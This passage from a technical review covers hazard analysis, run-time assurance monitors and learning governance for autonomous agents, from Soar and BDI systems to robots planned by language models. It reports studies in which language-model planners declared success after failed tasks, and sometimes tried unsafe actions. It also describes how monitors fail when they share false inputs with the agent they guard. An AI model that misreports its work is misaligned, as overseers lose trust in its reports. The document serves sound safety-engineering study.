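| Run-time assurance filter | Distance from the lead aircraft and from the edge of the permitted airspace | Changes the network's command as little as possible |
| Envelope protection monitor | The wingman's own flight, such as its speed, roll and angle of attack | Switches control to the safety pilot |
| Safety pilot | The whole situation | Takes control |

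The STPA showed that the safeguards needed their own requirements. The filter can keep the aircraft in the safe set only if the aircraft starts there, so something must check the starting position before each test. The crew may need to enter new airspace boundaries during the flight. After debating where to check these entries, Hobbs and colleagues decided to do it before the filter receives them. The pilot should be flying when a boundary changes.

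The safeguards can also interfere with each other. If the filter commands a hard turn to avoid a collision, the turn could exceed the envelope monitor's limits, and the monitor would hand the aircraft to the pilot mid-turn. The filter must therefore stay within the monitor's limits, with a margin for sensor noise. Hobbs and colleagues added excessively aggressive manoeuvres as a hazard, based on a "do no harm" requirement for an earlier automatic system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground.

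The analysis treats some undesirable conditions as soft safety constraints rather than strict limits. For example, crossing the lead aircraft's jet wash quickly may be harmless, but staying in it could damage the wingman or make it lose control. Developers use these constraints to train the network, but the filter does not enforce them. The pilot must know this, because otherwise they may wait for the filter to intervene.

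If the filter fails, it must send an error signal that automatically gives the pilot control. If the envelope monitor fails, it must also default to the pilot. These requirements are sensible for a test, but they make a person the last resort in almost every case. An operational wingman would have nobody on board, and Hobbs and colleagues say their analysis covers only part of what such a system would need.

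The control structure has a further weakness. Run-time assurance is supposed to be completely independent of the main controller, yet the network, the filter and the envelope monitor all receive the same position reports. If the lead aircraft reports a position 100 metres from its true one, the network steers for the wrong place and the filter calculates an adequate separation from the reported position. The envelope monitor detects nothing wrong because the wingman itself is flying normally. Only the pilot has independent information, from looking out of the window.

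The analysis calls for checks that each reported value is reasonable, but a plausible position can still be wrong. It also requires a contingency plan for missing or inaccurate reports, and describes writing one for every scenario as a considerable task.

The planned tests include one network trained with the filter on and one trained without it. This comparison is useful because a network trained with the filter may never be exposed to the results of its worst commands, and could learn to rely on the filter to correct them.

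### The robot that stops at five centimetres

*Safe-ROS* uses a cognitive agent as the monitor rather than as the system being monitored. The robot is a small four-wheeled vehicle for routine inspections at nuclear sites. Unverified navigation software plans its route and drives it. A separate BDI agent must stop the robot if an obstacle comes within 5 centimetres.

The agent has a single plan. When the laser scanner reports an obstacle closer than 5 centimetres, another program gives the agent the belief "too close". The agent then sends a stop signal and adds the belief "stopped". An interceptor between the navigation software and the wheels normally passes on speed commands. When it receives the stop signal, it sends a speed of zero instead.

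The researchers checked two parts of this. They used the model checker AJPF to prove that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. They used Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier, to prove that the interceptor sends only zero speeds when a stop is requested, and that otherwise it passes commands on unchanged.

The first proof is much weaker than it may seem. The agent's plan adds the belief "stopped" right after sending the signal, without any feedback from the wheels, so the property would hold even if the robot's brakes had failed. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, because AJPF cannot express one. The researchers acknowledge that the proof does not cover perception errors, delayed messages or faults in the motors.

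The second proof covers a model of the interceptor, not the Python program that runs on the robot. The two seem to differ in how a stop ends. In the model, a stop lasts until a message cancels it, but in the description of the robot, normal driving resumes when no new stop signals arrive.

The simulation and laboratory tests are better evidence that the robot stops. The researchers moved cones and barrels from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and it stopped in every case. In simulation, the agent intervened so often that the researchers had to adjust the navigation software to keep its routes away from obstacles. The agent still had to intervene several times after that, which suggests that the navigation software needed a monitor.

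A rule based only on distance also limits how fast the robot can safely drive. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared and needs a tenth of a second to react, it can stop within 5 centimetres only from speeds below about 0.3 metres per second. A faster robot would need a rule that includes speed, as the truck's margin does.

The researchers concede that a hardware cut-off could do the agent's current job. A cognitive agent would be more useful for tasks a cut-off cannot do, such as guiding the robot back to a door. They leave this to future work. The agent would then need waypoints, a map and more plans, and would be harder to verify.

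### Safe states, sensors and time

Run-time assurance works best when the system can always do something safe. For the truck, this is usually stopping. An aircraft cannot stop, and a boat that stops in a shipping lane may still be in a ferry's path. The inspection robot could also stop somewhere hazardous. While its stop is in force, it cannot back out, so someone may have to retrieve it from a place that people are supposed to avoid. Engineers therefore have to analyse the fallback manoeuvre as carefully as the command it replaces.

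A safeguard can also prevent an action that the system needs. Harper illustrates the limits of intelligent systems with the Lufthansa A320 accident at Warsaw in September 1993. Like the brakes in Leveson and Thomas's wet-runway example, the aircraft's spoilers and thrust reversers could not activate until the sensors detected a touchdown, a precaution against deploying them in the air. The detection came several seconds too late, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

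The time available depends on assumptions about how others move. The truck's 7-metre boundary assumed that the person was standing still. If the person walks towards the truck at 1.5 metres per second, they cover 3 metres in the two seconds the truck takes to stop, so the boundary moves to 10 metres. If the person's position was measured half a second ago, the truck and the person have since come another 3.25 metres closer, and the boundary is 13.25 metres. Where containers block the view beyond 8 metres, the truck would have to slow to about 3 metres per second. The survey boat's monitor is far more constrained, because it must take over while the ferry is at least 800 metres away.

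A cautious boundary has a drawback too, because the monitor interrupts the agent more often and operators may be tempted to switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues require the filter to act only when necessary, and want designers to set acceptable rates for both missed dangers and false alarms. Designers could measure false alarms with a setup like that of a 2015 flight test, in which the collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have intervened and left the actual avoidance to the safety pilot.

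The most serious limitation is that the agent and the monitor can fail from the same cause. Suppose the agent gives a dangerous command in one encounter in 1,000, and the monitor misses one dangerous command in 10,000. If they fail independently, a dangerous command gets through once in 10 million encounters. But if a tenth of the agent's dangerous commands result from a false position that the monitor also uses, a dangerous command gets through at least once in 10,000 encounters, a thousand times as often. Improving the monitor's calculations would make almost no difference, because they would still use the false position.

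*Safe-ROS* has this problem because its navigation software and safety agent share a laser scanner and a computer. The researchers wrote the two in different programming languages, which gives some protection against a software fault that affects both, but none against a dirty scanner. They plan to use separate computers and sensors in a final version.

Independence also affects how much scrutiny the agent needs. A filter that must approve every command could help move the agent into software control category 3 of MIL-STD-882E. But a filter and an envelope monitor that read the same position report would probably not qualify as the independent safeguards that the category requires.

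### How far the two fields have converged

Some work directly links system safety engineering with cognitive architectures. The German proposal of 2007 cites the Soar manual alongside IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite work on Soar and ACT-R as well as a safety extension for AADL, a language for modeling aircraft systems. Dreany's dissertation has both fields in its title.

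These links have not produced a common literature. The 76 references in *Safe-ROS* include nuclear safety standards and several languages for BDI agents, but no work on Soar or ACT-R. There is also no common set of methods for building cognitive systems. Sanz and colleagues describe building them as a craft, in which each system is one of a kind and most never leave research. They also object that complete architectures commit a designer to too much in advance, and would prefer smaller, reusable patterns for functions such as recognition and learning. Such patterns would also help safety engineers, who could build up evidence for each one over several projects.

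*Assurance levels for decision making in autonomous intelligent systems and their safety* also describes cognitive techniques as immature, and proposes including a trustworthiness module in the system. *Safe AI* (2022) outlines a safety case for a spacecraft that lands on an asteroid. The case uses conventional verification for the planner, evidence of correct or nearly predictable behaviour for the perception neural networks, and run-time monitoring for the central safety properties. A team could divide the evidence for a Soar agent in a similar way, using model checking for its hand-written rules.

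Standards have moved towards bounding complex software, whatever it consists of. In 2018, Fisher and colleagues observed that standards and regulators generally ignored autonomy, apart from a few documents such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. ASTM had published F3269, a standard practice for safely bounding the flight of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions, in 2017. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) cites F3269 together with established aviation safety guidelines. IEEE 7009, published in 2024, covers the fail-safe design of autonomous systems. Researchers are also extending the idea of bounding from an aircraft's movements to its decisions, as in *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (2025). This is a step towards placing checks before a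 language model's plan.

Fielded systems provide the least evidence of convergence. The neural wingman was a hypothetical test, and the inspection robot has worked only in simulation and in a laboratory. Before anyone could use that robot at a British nuclear site, the site's operator or the regulator would have to accept the verification tools, and the researchers would need a complete safety argument. The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on F-16s since 2014, in an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, but the controller it guards is a human pilot.

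## Keeping the analysis valid while the system learns

Run-time assurance works the same way whatever the agent learns, but most of a hazard analysis goes out of date as the agent changes. The hazards usually stay the same, while the causes the analysts listed, the safeguards they relied on and the tests they ran all describe the agent as it was when they did the analysis.

### A rule learned at night

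The driverless freight-yard truck comes to a fork. Lanes A and B both lead to its loading dock and no rule favours either, so Soar reaches an impasse and opens a substate to compare them. One rule there prefers the shorter lane, which is A. Another rejects any lane in which someone is walking. It is two in the morning and the yard is empty, so the second rule does not fire. The agent chooses lane A, and chunking stores a new rule:

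*If lanes A and B both lead to the load's destination and lane A is shorter, prefer lane A.*

The rule about people contributed nothing to the result that night, so it left no trace in the chunk.

At noon, workers walk along lane A to the canteen. When the truck reaches the fork, the chunk fires and no impasse occurs, so Soar does not open the substate, which is the only place the rule about people can fire. The truck drives into a lane full of pedestrians. The hazard analysis had counted on two safeguards, choosing an empty lane and braking, but only the braking rules still work.

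A reviewer could easily approve this chunk, because lane A is shorter. The programmer can prevent the problem by having the comparison read the number of people in each lane, even when that number is zero. "Nobody in lane A" then becomes one of the chunk's conditions.

### A preference that reverses

Reinforcement learning can change what the truck does without adding a rule. At a blind corner between the containers, the truck can slow down or keep its speed. The engineers start it with an expected reward of 6 for slowing down and 4 for keeping speed. The truck earns 10 points for getting round the corner, minus one for each second lost, and slowing down costs four seconds. A collision scores −5,000. Soar usually picks the action with the higher estimate, but the engineers have set it to try the other one occasionally. In a simple case like this, where the reward arrives at once, the update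 after each pass might be:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

Each time the truck keeps its speed and meets nobody, it earns 10 points. Over four such passes, the estimate for keeping speed rises from 4 to 4.6, 5.14, 5.63 and then 6.06. The estimate for slowing down is still 6, so the truck now usually takes the corner at full speed.

The reward function is not the problem here. If one fast pass in 1,000 ends in a collision, keeping speed earns an average of 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 5,000 = 4.99 points, which is less than 6. But there is a 99.6% chance (0.999^4) that the first four fast passes all go well. The truck would then make about 1,000 fast passes, on average, before a collision corrected its estimate.

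An engineer comparing the rules before and after would find one changed number. A hand-written rule prohibiting full speed at blind corners would prevent the reversal, because prohibitions override learned estimates. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2018), a report for NASA by Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, describes the wider problem that a misinterpreted reward or a change in the outside world can make a learned component change its behaviour in ways nobody intended or could predict.

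### Four ways to govern learning

The simplest policy is to freeze learning at release. In Soar, this means switching off chunking and reinforcement learning, and stopping the agent from storing new facts that safety-related rules read. The truck keeps whatever it learned in simulation, so it doesn't have to deliberate over familiar situations. Every test, proof and hour of driving still applies to the software in service. Some aviation suppliers already work this way. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes Ford, an industry speaker, as saying of his company's learned systems that "they don't learn on the aircraft".

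Developers can also let the agent continue learning offline and release the results in versions. The trucks record the situations that caused impasses, and developers replay them in a simulator with chunking switched on. They review the new chunks, repeat the affected tests and send the same version to every truck. Because all the trucks run identical software, their operating hours can still be added together.

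Reviewing candidate chunks takes the most work. If each of 100 trucks meets one situation a day that would produce a chunk, a monthly release has about 3,000 candidates. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take 1,000 hours, although many would probably be duplicates.

An automatic check could reduce that work, or let a truck add rules between releases. Each new chunk would wait in quarantine until a model checker had searched the whole rule set, including the chunk, for violations of the safety requirements. Soar puts chunks into use immediately, so developers would have to build the quarantine themselves. They would also have to check quarantined chunks together. One chunk might create a preference for lane A over lane B, and another the reverse. Each could pass alone, but if both fired, the truck would reach an impasse.

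The check also detects only violations of its stated requirements. The chunk learned at night would pass every requirement about braking. It would fail only if someone had written a requirement that the truck not choose a lane with people in it when an empty one is available.

Finally, the agent can learn freely inside a fixed safety boundary that run-time assurance enforces. This is the only one of the four policies that lets the truck adapt at once without anyone checking what it has learned. It suits hazards that engineers can express as a limit on speed or distance, but it does not cover others. For example, a boundary on stopping distance would not prevent the truck from learning to park across a fire exit.

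Learning can also make the truck depend more on the boundary. If a safety device fails once in 10,000 demands and the agent needs it once a week, the average time between failures is about 190 years. If the agent learns to drive so aggressively that it needs the device 50 times a day, the average falls to 200 days, even though the device is as reliable as before.

A team can set a different learning policy for each part of the system. For the truck, it would make sense to freeze everything that affects braking and to change lane choice through versioned releases. The truck could learn freely where mistakes only waste time, such as when choosing a parking bay, provided the parking rules cannot change anything the braking rules read.

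### Learned rules in a NASA drone example

In *Creating Formal Characterizations of Routine Contingency Management in Commercial Aviation*, Neogi, Holbrook and colleagues let a Soar agent learn and then verified the rules it had learned. They began with what people do to keep flights safe, which accident investigations tend to leave out. In NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, they found 29 reports about certain arrival routes into Charlotte Douglas International Airport. These contained 99 statements about pilots and controllers coping with disruptions, which the researchers sorted into 19 strategies under four headings: anticipate, monitor, respond and learn. One strategy is to prepare an alternative plan and decide in advance what will trigger it. Another is to watch for signs that the current plan will stop working.

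The researchers then wrote Soar rules for several of these strategies and applied them to a remotely operated cargo drone that loses its radio link. The drone's contingency plan sets a timer, and if the link has not returned when the timer runs out, the drone usually flies back to base. Contingency 2 covers populated and lightly populated areas and has a one-minute timer, while Contingency 3 covers lightly populated areas and has an eight-minute timer. Both apply if the drone loses its link over a lightly populated area, which gave the agent an opportunity to learn. Its learning was limited by the requirement that the drone spend no more than one minute over a populated area without a link.

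The strategy rules guided what the agent could learn. They made it project whether it would reach a populated area before the timer ran out. Over repeated trial flights, it compared timers of one, two, four and eight minutes and learned to prefer shorter ones because its projections of where people lived were uncertain. If a town begins 90 seconds ahead, a four-minute timer takes the drone two and a half minutes into the populated area, compared with half a minute for a two-minute timer.

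A program translated the agent, including its learned rules, for the model checker Uppaal. Neogi and colleagues checked six requirements:

- If the drone loses its link, the agent starts a timer that runs until the link returns.
- Over a populated or lightly populated area, the agent starts contingency 2.
- Over a lightly populated area, the agent starts contingency 3.
- Over an unpopulated area, once the agent has taken control, it starts contingency 4, in which the drone keeps its course and descends to try to regain the link.
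- If the agent has control and the one-minute timer has run out over a populated area, it commands the drone to turn back.
- When operators tie, the agent resolves the tie with learned rules.

The two parts of the last requirement took an average of 1.2 and 21 seconds to check on a laptop, and the longest of 100 runs took 24 seconds. That is fast enough to check a new rule between flights, but too slow to check one during an encounter. Neogi and colleagues conclude that the approach scales, but we can't tell from times for one small agent how checking time grows as rules accumulate.

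The requirements also don't ensure that the drone stays within the one-minute limit over the town. With the two-minute timer, the drone turns back after half a minute over the town and needs about another half minute to fly out, so with the time spent turning it exceeds the limit. The fifth requirement covers the command to turn back but not the time the drone then takes to leave. The sixth requires the agent to resolve a tie with the best solution it has learned, which is not necessarily a safe one.

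The learned rule shows how much a chunk can omit. Whenever the agent is considering both a two-minute and a four-minute timer, the rule favours the two-minute one. It has no condition about the radio link or the people below. Neogi and colleagues interpret it as a tendency to check the ground more often, but it compares only the lengths of the timers. If the drone has just left a town and open country lies ahead, a shorter timer sends it back over the town sooner. The rule would still favour the shorter timer unless the rules that propose timers already exclude this situation.

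The study shows that engineers can extract learned Soar rules, translate them and check them automatically. It is less informative about learning in service, because the researchers verified the rules after the trials rather than as each rule formed. They conclude that the agent became more resilient, but give no before-and-after measurements.

### What regulators accept

The FAA distinguishes "learned AI", which stays fixed in operation, from "learning AI", which continues to change. Under Version I of the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a manufacturer may collect data in service and use it to train an update offline, but each new version must go through safety assurance.

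The FAA considers it impossible to qualify each version of an AI that learns in operation, so assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The agency treats such systems as a research topic and expects they may need new regulations, for instance for active monitoring or recurrent certification.

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance that covered supervised learning and some unsupervised learning, and left reinforcement learning for later. EASA would not at first accept machine learning in items at the two highest assurance levels. A third issue, proposed in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement (EASA, 2026). The consultation closed on 12 August.

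The addition of symbolic AI matters for cognitive architectures because a Soar agent that reasons in substates would probably count as symbolic AI, even with chunking switched off. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, the term covers systems in which a reasoning engine draws its own inferences from a store of knowledge, but not traditional programs whose rules people wrote by hand and can trace completely.

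EASA is also turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA asks for configuration control (a record of exactly which version is in service) and ways to detect data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The paper does not set out a way to approve a system that keeps learning in flight. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* (July 2026) reports that both the FAA and EASA are still developing their guidance on machine learning.

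The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, allows more change. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit with its original application a plan that describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The guidance also sets out when a modification still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

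The truck's team could borrow this idea from the FDA. A plan could allow the reward estimates for choosing a lane to change within a stated range, and specify the tests to run before the truck uses the new values. A plan for chunks would be much harder to write because nobody knows in advance what the chunks will contain. The team could restrict which operators chunks may affect, but would still need to check each chunk.

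### Deciding what to reanalyse

Repeating the whole hazard analysis after every change would be impractical. The team needs to know which entries a change could invalidate, and can find out with a procedure like this:

1. For each entry in the analysis, record the rules, facts, sensors and operating conditions it depends on. Include any safety check that runs only inside a substate.
2. Log every learned change together with the situation that produced it.
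3. Compare the change with those dependencies. Reopen an entry if the change affects something it relies on, or could stop a safety check from running.
4. Repeat the affected analysis and tests, and replay recorded situations with and without the change.
5. Release the change only if the results are acceptable, and keep the previous version ready to restore.

The third step would catch the chunk learned at night, because the chunk prevents the substate from opening and the analysis relied on the comparison in that substate to keep the truck out of occupied lanes. A search for changes to the braking rules would miss the chunk.

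For the truck, the triggers might look like this:

| Change | When to reanalyse | What to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| New chunk | Before use, if it affects a safety-related choice or bypasses a safety check | Loss scenarios, fault-tree branches for a wrong choice, model checking |
| Reward estimate | When it changes which action ranks first, or leaves its approved range | Scenarios in which the agent gives or withholds the wrong command, simulation tests |
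| New map entry or other stored fact | When a safety-related rule reads it | Scenarios involving false beliefs, checks on the source of the fact |
| Retrained pedestrian detector | Before every release | Data hazard analysis, detection rates, the detector's figures in the fault tree |
| New brakes, tyres or sensors | Before the truck returns to work | FMEA, stopping distances, the safety boundary |
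| New routes, loads or working hours | Before the change, if the yard plans it | The list of hazards, unsafe control actions, all timing assumptions |

Ordinary replanning is not in the table because it does not change long-term memory. It becomes a trigger if the truck plans a route through a place the analysis did not cover.

Neogi and colleagues' drone logs its decisions to turn back so that other agents can use them. In a fleet that shares learning this way, an unsuitable lesson from one machine can spread to all the others, so the team should analyse each shared lesson as a change to the whole fleet.

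### Signs that an assumption has failed

Some assumptions fail without any recorded change to the software. Stringer and colleagues propose a way to detect this in a belief-desire-intention agent. The agent stores the expected result of every action, including limits on time and energy, and compares it with what happens. An action starts as "functional", becomes "suspect" when it is failing and "deprecated" after repeated failures. The agent then looks for an alternative or learns a new description of the action.

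This is a useful signal for worn motors and blocked routes, but a safety team should apply a stricter standard. Although the agent may dismiss an isolated failure as an anomaly and try again, one unexpected approach to a pedestrian should be enough to start an investigation. The design also assumes that every report the agent receives is correct, so a faulty sensor could hide the failure.

Relearning can hide a failure too. If the survey boat's turns start taking 55 seconds, the agent could update its description from 40 seconds to 55 and classify the action as working again. Its self-model would then be accurate, but the hazard analysis would still assume 40 seconds. The team should store the analysis's figures where the agent cannot change them and set an alarm for any measurement that exceeds them.

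Other useful signals include:

- The run-time monitor intervenes more often. If it normally intervenes twice a month and the interventions are independent, seven or more in one month would happen by chance less than once in 200 months.
- The agent reaches unfamiliar impasses, which suggests that it is meeting situations its rules do not cover.
- A familiar impasse stops occurring, which may mean that a chunk has replaced the deliberation.
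- Sensor readings move outside the range in the tests, or the camera images start to look different from the training data.
- Two trucks give different commands in the same recorded situation, although they are supposed to run the same version.

The team can produce the last signal deliberately by running every truck's current rules each night on a fixed set of recorded encounters and comparing the commands with those of the released version. This test would have revealed the reversed preference at the blind corner before anyone stepped out from behind the containers.

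Each signal also needs a response decided in advance. For the truck, it might be a lower speed limit, a return to the previous version or a controlled stop. Stringer and colleagues recommend a controlled stop over attempted recovery where learning from failure would be unsafe.

### When the environment changes and the software does not

Conditions in the yard can change even when the software is frozen. Suppose workers switch to new clothing that the pedestrian detector has rarely seen, and the proportion of people it misses rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. With 200 encounters a day, that is an increase from about one missed person every five days to two a day. If a new version takes six weeks, the frozen detector will miss about 84 people in that time instead of eight or nine. The laser scanner may catch most of them, but the analysis assumed that the scanner would be needed much less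 often.

This is a good objection to freezing the software and leaving it alone, but a weaker argument for learning in service, because the truck gets no feedback when its detector misses someone. The detector's output is the same for a missed person as for an empty lane. The truck might learn only after a near miss, or it might learn from a run of uneventful trips that the lane is safe.

The FAA treats a learned AI's departure from its original operating conditions as an in-service safety problem, as it would for conventional equipment. The yard could do the same by lowering the speed limit, closing the narrowest lanes or withdrawing the new clothing until the detector is retrained. These measures are easier to analyse than a change to the network, and the yard can introduce them the same day.

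The case for learning in service is stronger when conditions change faster than developers can release updates and stopping is dangerous. An underwater vehicle that loses a thruster far from its support ship may have to learn to steer with the others. Its developers could prepare for this by limiting what it may adjust, testing the learning process with different thruster failures, and setting a minimum distance from the seabed that no learned command can override. They would still have to show that the damaged vehicle can keep that distance, because a distance calculated for four working thrusters may not be safe with three.

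## Hazard analysis when a language model does the planning

Hazard analysis works best when engineers can read an agent's rules, or when a neural network has one narrow job, such as flying past a tree. It works less well when a language model does the planning, because nobody can list the model's rules and anyone who talks to the robot can give it a job that its designers never considered.

Suppose the hospital robot keeps its wheels, sensors and memories, but a language model replaces the Soar rules that chose its actions. A nurse can now ask it to take soup to room 4 and tidy up while it is there. The old hazards remain, such as hitting a patient. But "tidy up" is vague, and the robot could create a new hazard by moving a walking frame out of a patient's reach.

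### Eight tools and no rules

Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, built a simulated household robot of this kind. Its working memory is the text in the model's current context plus a scratchpad for notes, and its episodic memory holds searchable reports of past tasks. The model acts by calling eight tools, including "look around", "move to", "grab" and "place". The tools that act on the world return a result showing whether they worked.

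The short list of tools helps a hazard analyst, who can ask STPA's usual questions about each one, such as when placing an object would be unsafe. But the analyst cannot list the conditions under which the language model will call each tool. The process model is also harder to find than in Soar. Shaji and colleagues' robot does not update any explicit record of where objects are, so the language model has to infer their locations from the text it is given.

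The robot first had to put a mug, a box and a cube in a cupboard. Three of the four models always managed this, and Qwen3 Coder did so in 80% of runs. The robot then had to swap the mug and the cube, which meant finding a temporary place for one of them. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 44% of runs, Qwen3 Coder in 66% and DeepSeek V3.1 in 76%. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in every run, but it had only 16 runs.

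All three models that failed reported success after at least some of their failures. DeepSeek V3.1 did so after every one, about 75 failed swaps. The robot stores these reports in its episodic memory, so it can later retrieve a failed plan labelled as a success. It then acts on a false record, as Milstar's flight controller did, except that the robot wrote the record itself. Shaji and colleagues recommend a separate check of the outcome, which would prevent this.

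Slow responses are another problem. Claude Sonnet 4 took 30 to 150 seconds to answer each request, while the survey boat had 46.7 seconds to decide on a turn.

When told to put all the objects away on the shelf, many of the models also tried to pick up the television. The simulator prevented this, but a strong robot in a real living room might have picked it up.

### When a list of functions is not enough

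Many manufacturers start with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which engineers list a system's functions and work out what could go wrong with each. Chen, Li and colleagues argue in *ARGOS* (2026) that this method fails for a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language. The list might contain "navigate" and "lift", but every instruction combines these functions with different objects, people and surroundings, and nobody can list all the combinations.

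Chen and colleagues also point out that risks interact. An analyst who considers a running child and a bowl of hot soup separately will find the risks of a collision and a spill, but may miss that the robot could stop sharply to avoid the child and throw the soup over them.

Their alternative, ARGOS, starts from the properties of people, things and activities. Given the instruction to deliver hot soup while a child is playing, it works like this:

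1. A parser picks out the main terms, such as "child" and "delivery".
2. A search program matches each term to a rule base written by experts. "Child" brings up unpredictability and sudden sideways movement, and "delivery" brings up stability and a gentle grip.
3. A language model combines up to three of these factors into a hazard scenario, in this case the sharp stop that spills the soup.
4. The program retrieves relevant parts of ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, along with the robot's physical limits. The model uses them to write a safety requirement.

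The soup requirement was to limit deceleration when the robot carries something hot, so that it brakes gradually instead of stopping at once. This requirement needs its own hazard analysis. A robot moving at 1 metre per second stops in 25 centimetres if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If its braking is limited to 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs a full metre and may hit the child. Halving its speed reduces the distance to 25 centimetres again, so the team should also limit the speed, or put a lid on the soup.

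Chen and colleagues expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365. They compared ARGOS with the same language model given either a plain prompt or a prompt to reason through the physics step by step. Three people scored 108 of the scenarios from 1 to 10 without knowing which method had produced them. For uncovering rare or hidden risks, ARGOS averaged 7.26, the plain prompt 6.43 and the step-by-step prompt 5.29. The step-by-step scenarios were orderly but repetitive, and one set described slipping six times.

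The lead over the plain prompt is modest, given that scores within each group typically varied by more than two points. The scores measure the quality of the scenarios and don't show how many hazards the method missed.

ARGOS also depends on a list, a rule base that experts have to write. In one example, a robot handles a rose near a balloon. The language model on its own set a speed limit, which would not stop a thorn from bursting the balloon. ARGOS retrieved the entry on thorns from its rule base and limited the robot's force instead. A list of properties is a better starting point than a list of functions, because the same properties recur in many instructions. But if no expert has entered a property, ARGOS can rely only on the model's own knowledge.

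### Twelve questions before the robot moves

A team could use ARGOS during design. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, instead analyse each command just before the robot carries it out. Their system, SafeGate, has a language model look for four categories of hazard at three levels, which gives twelve cells. For the command "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", the cells might contain:

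| Level | Physical | Psychological | Operational | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task (the command alone) | Coffee can scald | None obvious | The robot may not hold a full cup level | A hot cup remains where the robot leaves it |
| Environment (adds the scene) | A toy on the floor could tip the robot | The robot would enter a bedroom unannounced | A vase hides the cup from the camera | The only free surface is above a cot |
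| User (adds the person) | The daughter may be a toddler | A large arm reaching towards her may frighten her | There may be two girls in the room | She may have to avoid caffeine |

At the user level, the model must flag what it does not know, such as the daughter's age, instead of assuming that it is harmless. SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template that people have written, and applies fixed rules in this order:

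1. If no precaution can prevent a severe hazard, it rejects the command. An example is throwing a knife at someone.
2. If it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented, it asks the user.
3. If a hazard has no template, it holds the command until someone writes one.
4. If critical information is missing, or the model is unsure about a critical hazard, it asks the user.
5. Otherwise, it authorises the command.

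An authorised command receives a "task safety contract" with three kinds of check. Invariants, such as the cup staying upright, must hold throughout the task. Guards must hold before a particular action; for example, the daughter must be seated before the robot hands her the cup. Abort conditions, such as someone running towards the robot, make it stop. SafeGate checks the plan against the contract before the robot moves, and a monitor repeats the checks during the task. If the monitor finds a violation, the robot halts at once and accepts no further actions. This is a sensible default, but it could cause the accident that ARGOS found if the robot is carrying hot soup.

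Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate's decisions to authorise, ask or reject on 230 commands that experts had labelled safe, unsafe or ambiguous. They compared it with two language models given only a prompt, and with two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, which check commands against constraints but cannot ask questions. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o.

| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands on which it asked |
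|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot ask |

SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe commands, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. GPT-4o with a prompt also authorised none, so SafeGate's measured advantage is that it blocks far fewer harmless commands. This improves safety because people will soon find a way around a robot that refuses harmless requests, such as fetching a towel.

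The results for ambiguous commands are more worrying. SafeGate asked for clarification on 13 of them and authorised or rejected the other 33 or so without asking. Obi and colleagues say that it could resolve some of these by reasoning, but their figures do not separate the ones it authorised from the ones it rejected. GPT-4o with a prompt did much better on the ambiguous commands.

Another test used 30 simulated household scenarios in which the danger came from a combination of factors, from missing information, or from the state in which the room would be left. SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard authorised 28. However, a gate that refused everything would also have achieved a perfect score, because the test included no safe scenarios.

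SafeGate applies fixed rules to a list of hazards that a language model wrote, so it can miss any hazard the model leaves out. For example, if the list omits that a patient needs the walking frame, none of the first four rules applies and the fifth authorises the command.

### How often models plan something dangerous

*SafeMind* (2025) tests this with 5,558 samples, most of which pair a household instruction with an image. It divides an agent's reasoning into four stages (understanding the task, perceiving the surroundings, making a plan and choosing actions) and has a type of test for each. Each safety rule forbids a state, requires one action before another, or sets a time limit.

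The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent broke no safety rule. ReAct is a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. SafeMindAgent is the paper's own design, which checks the task, the plan and the actions against stored safety knowledge. Both use GPT-4o.

| Where the danger lies | Example | GPT-4o alone | ReAct | SafeMindAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
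| In the instruction | Pour hot water near the dog | 10.3% | 29.8% | 58.1% |
| In the surroundings | Turn on the microwave with a cat inside | 19.1% | 42.2% | 72.8% |
| In the order of steps | Turn on the stove before filling the pot | 61.1% | 52.7% | 78.5% |
| In breaking a stated rule | Pour the oil within two steps of turning on the stove | 89.7% | 82.0% | 92.5% |
| Weighted average | | 37.2% | 47.4% | 71.9% |

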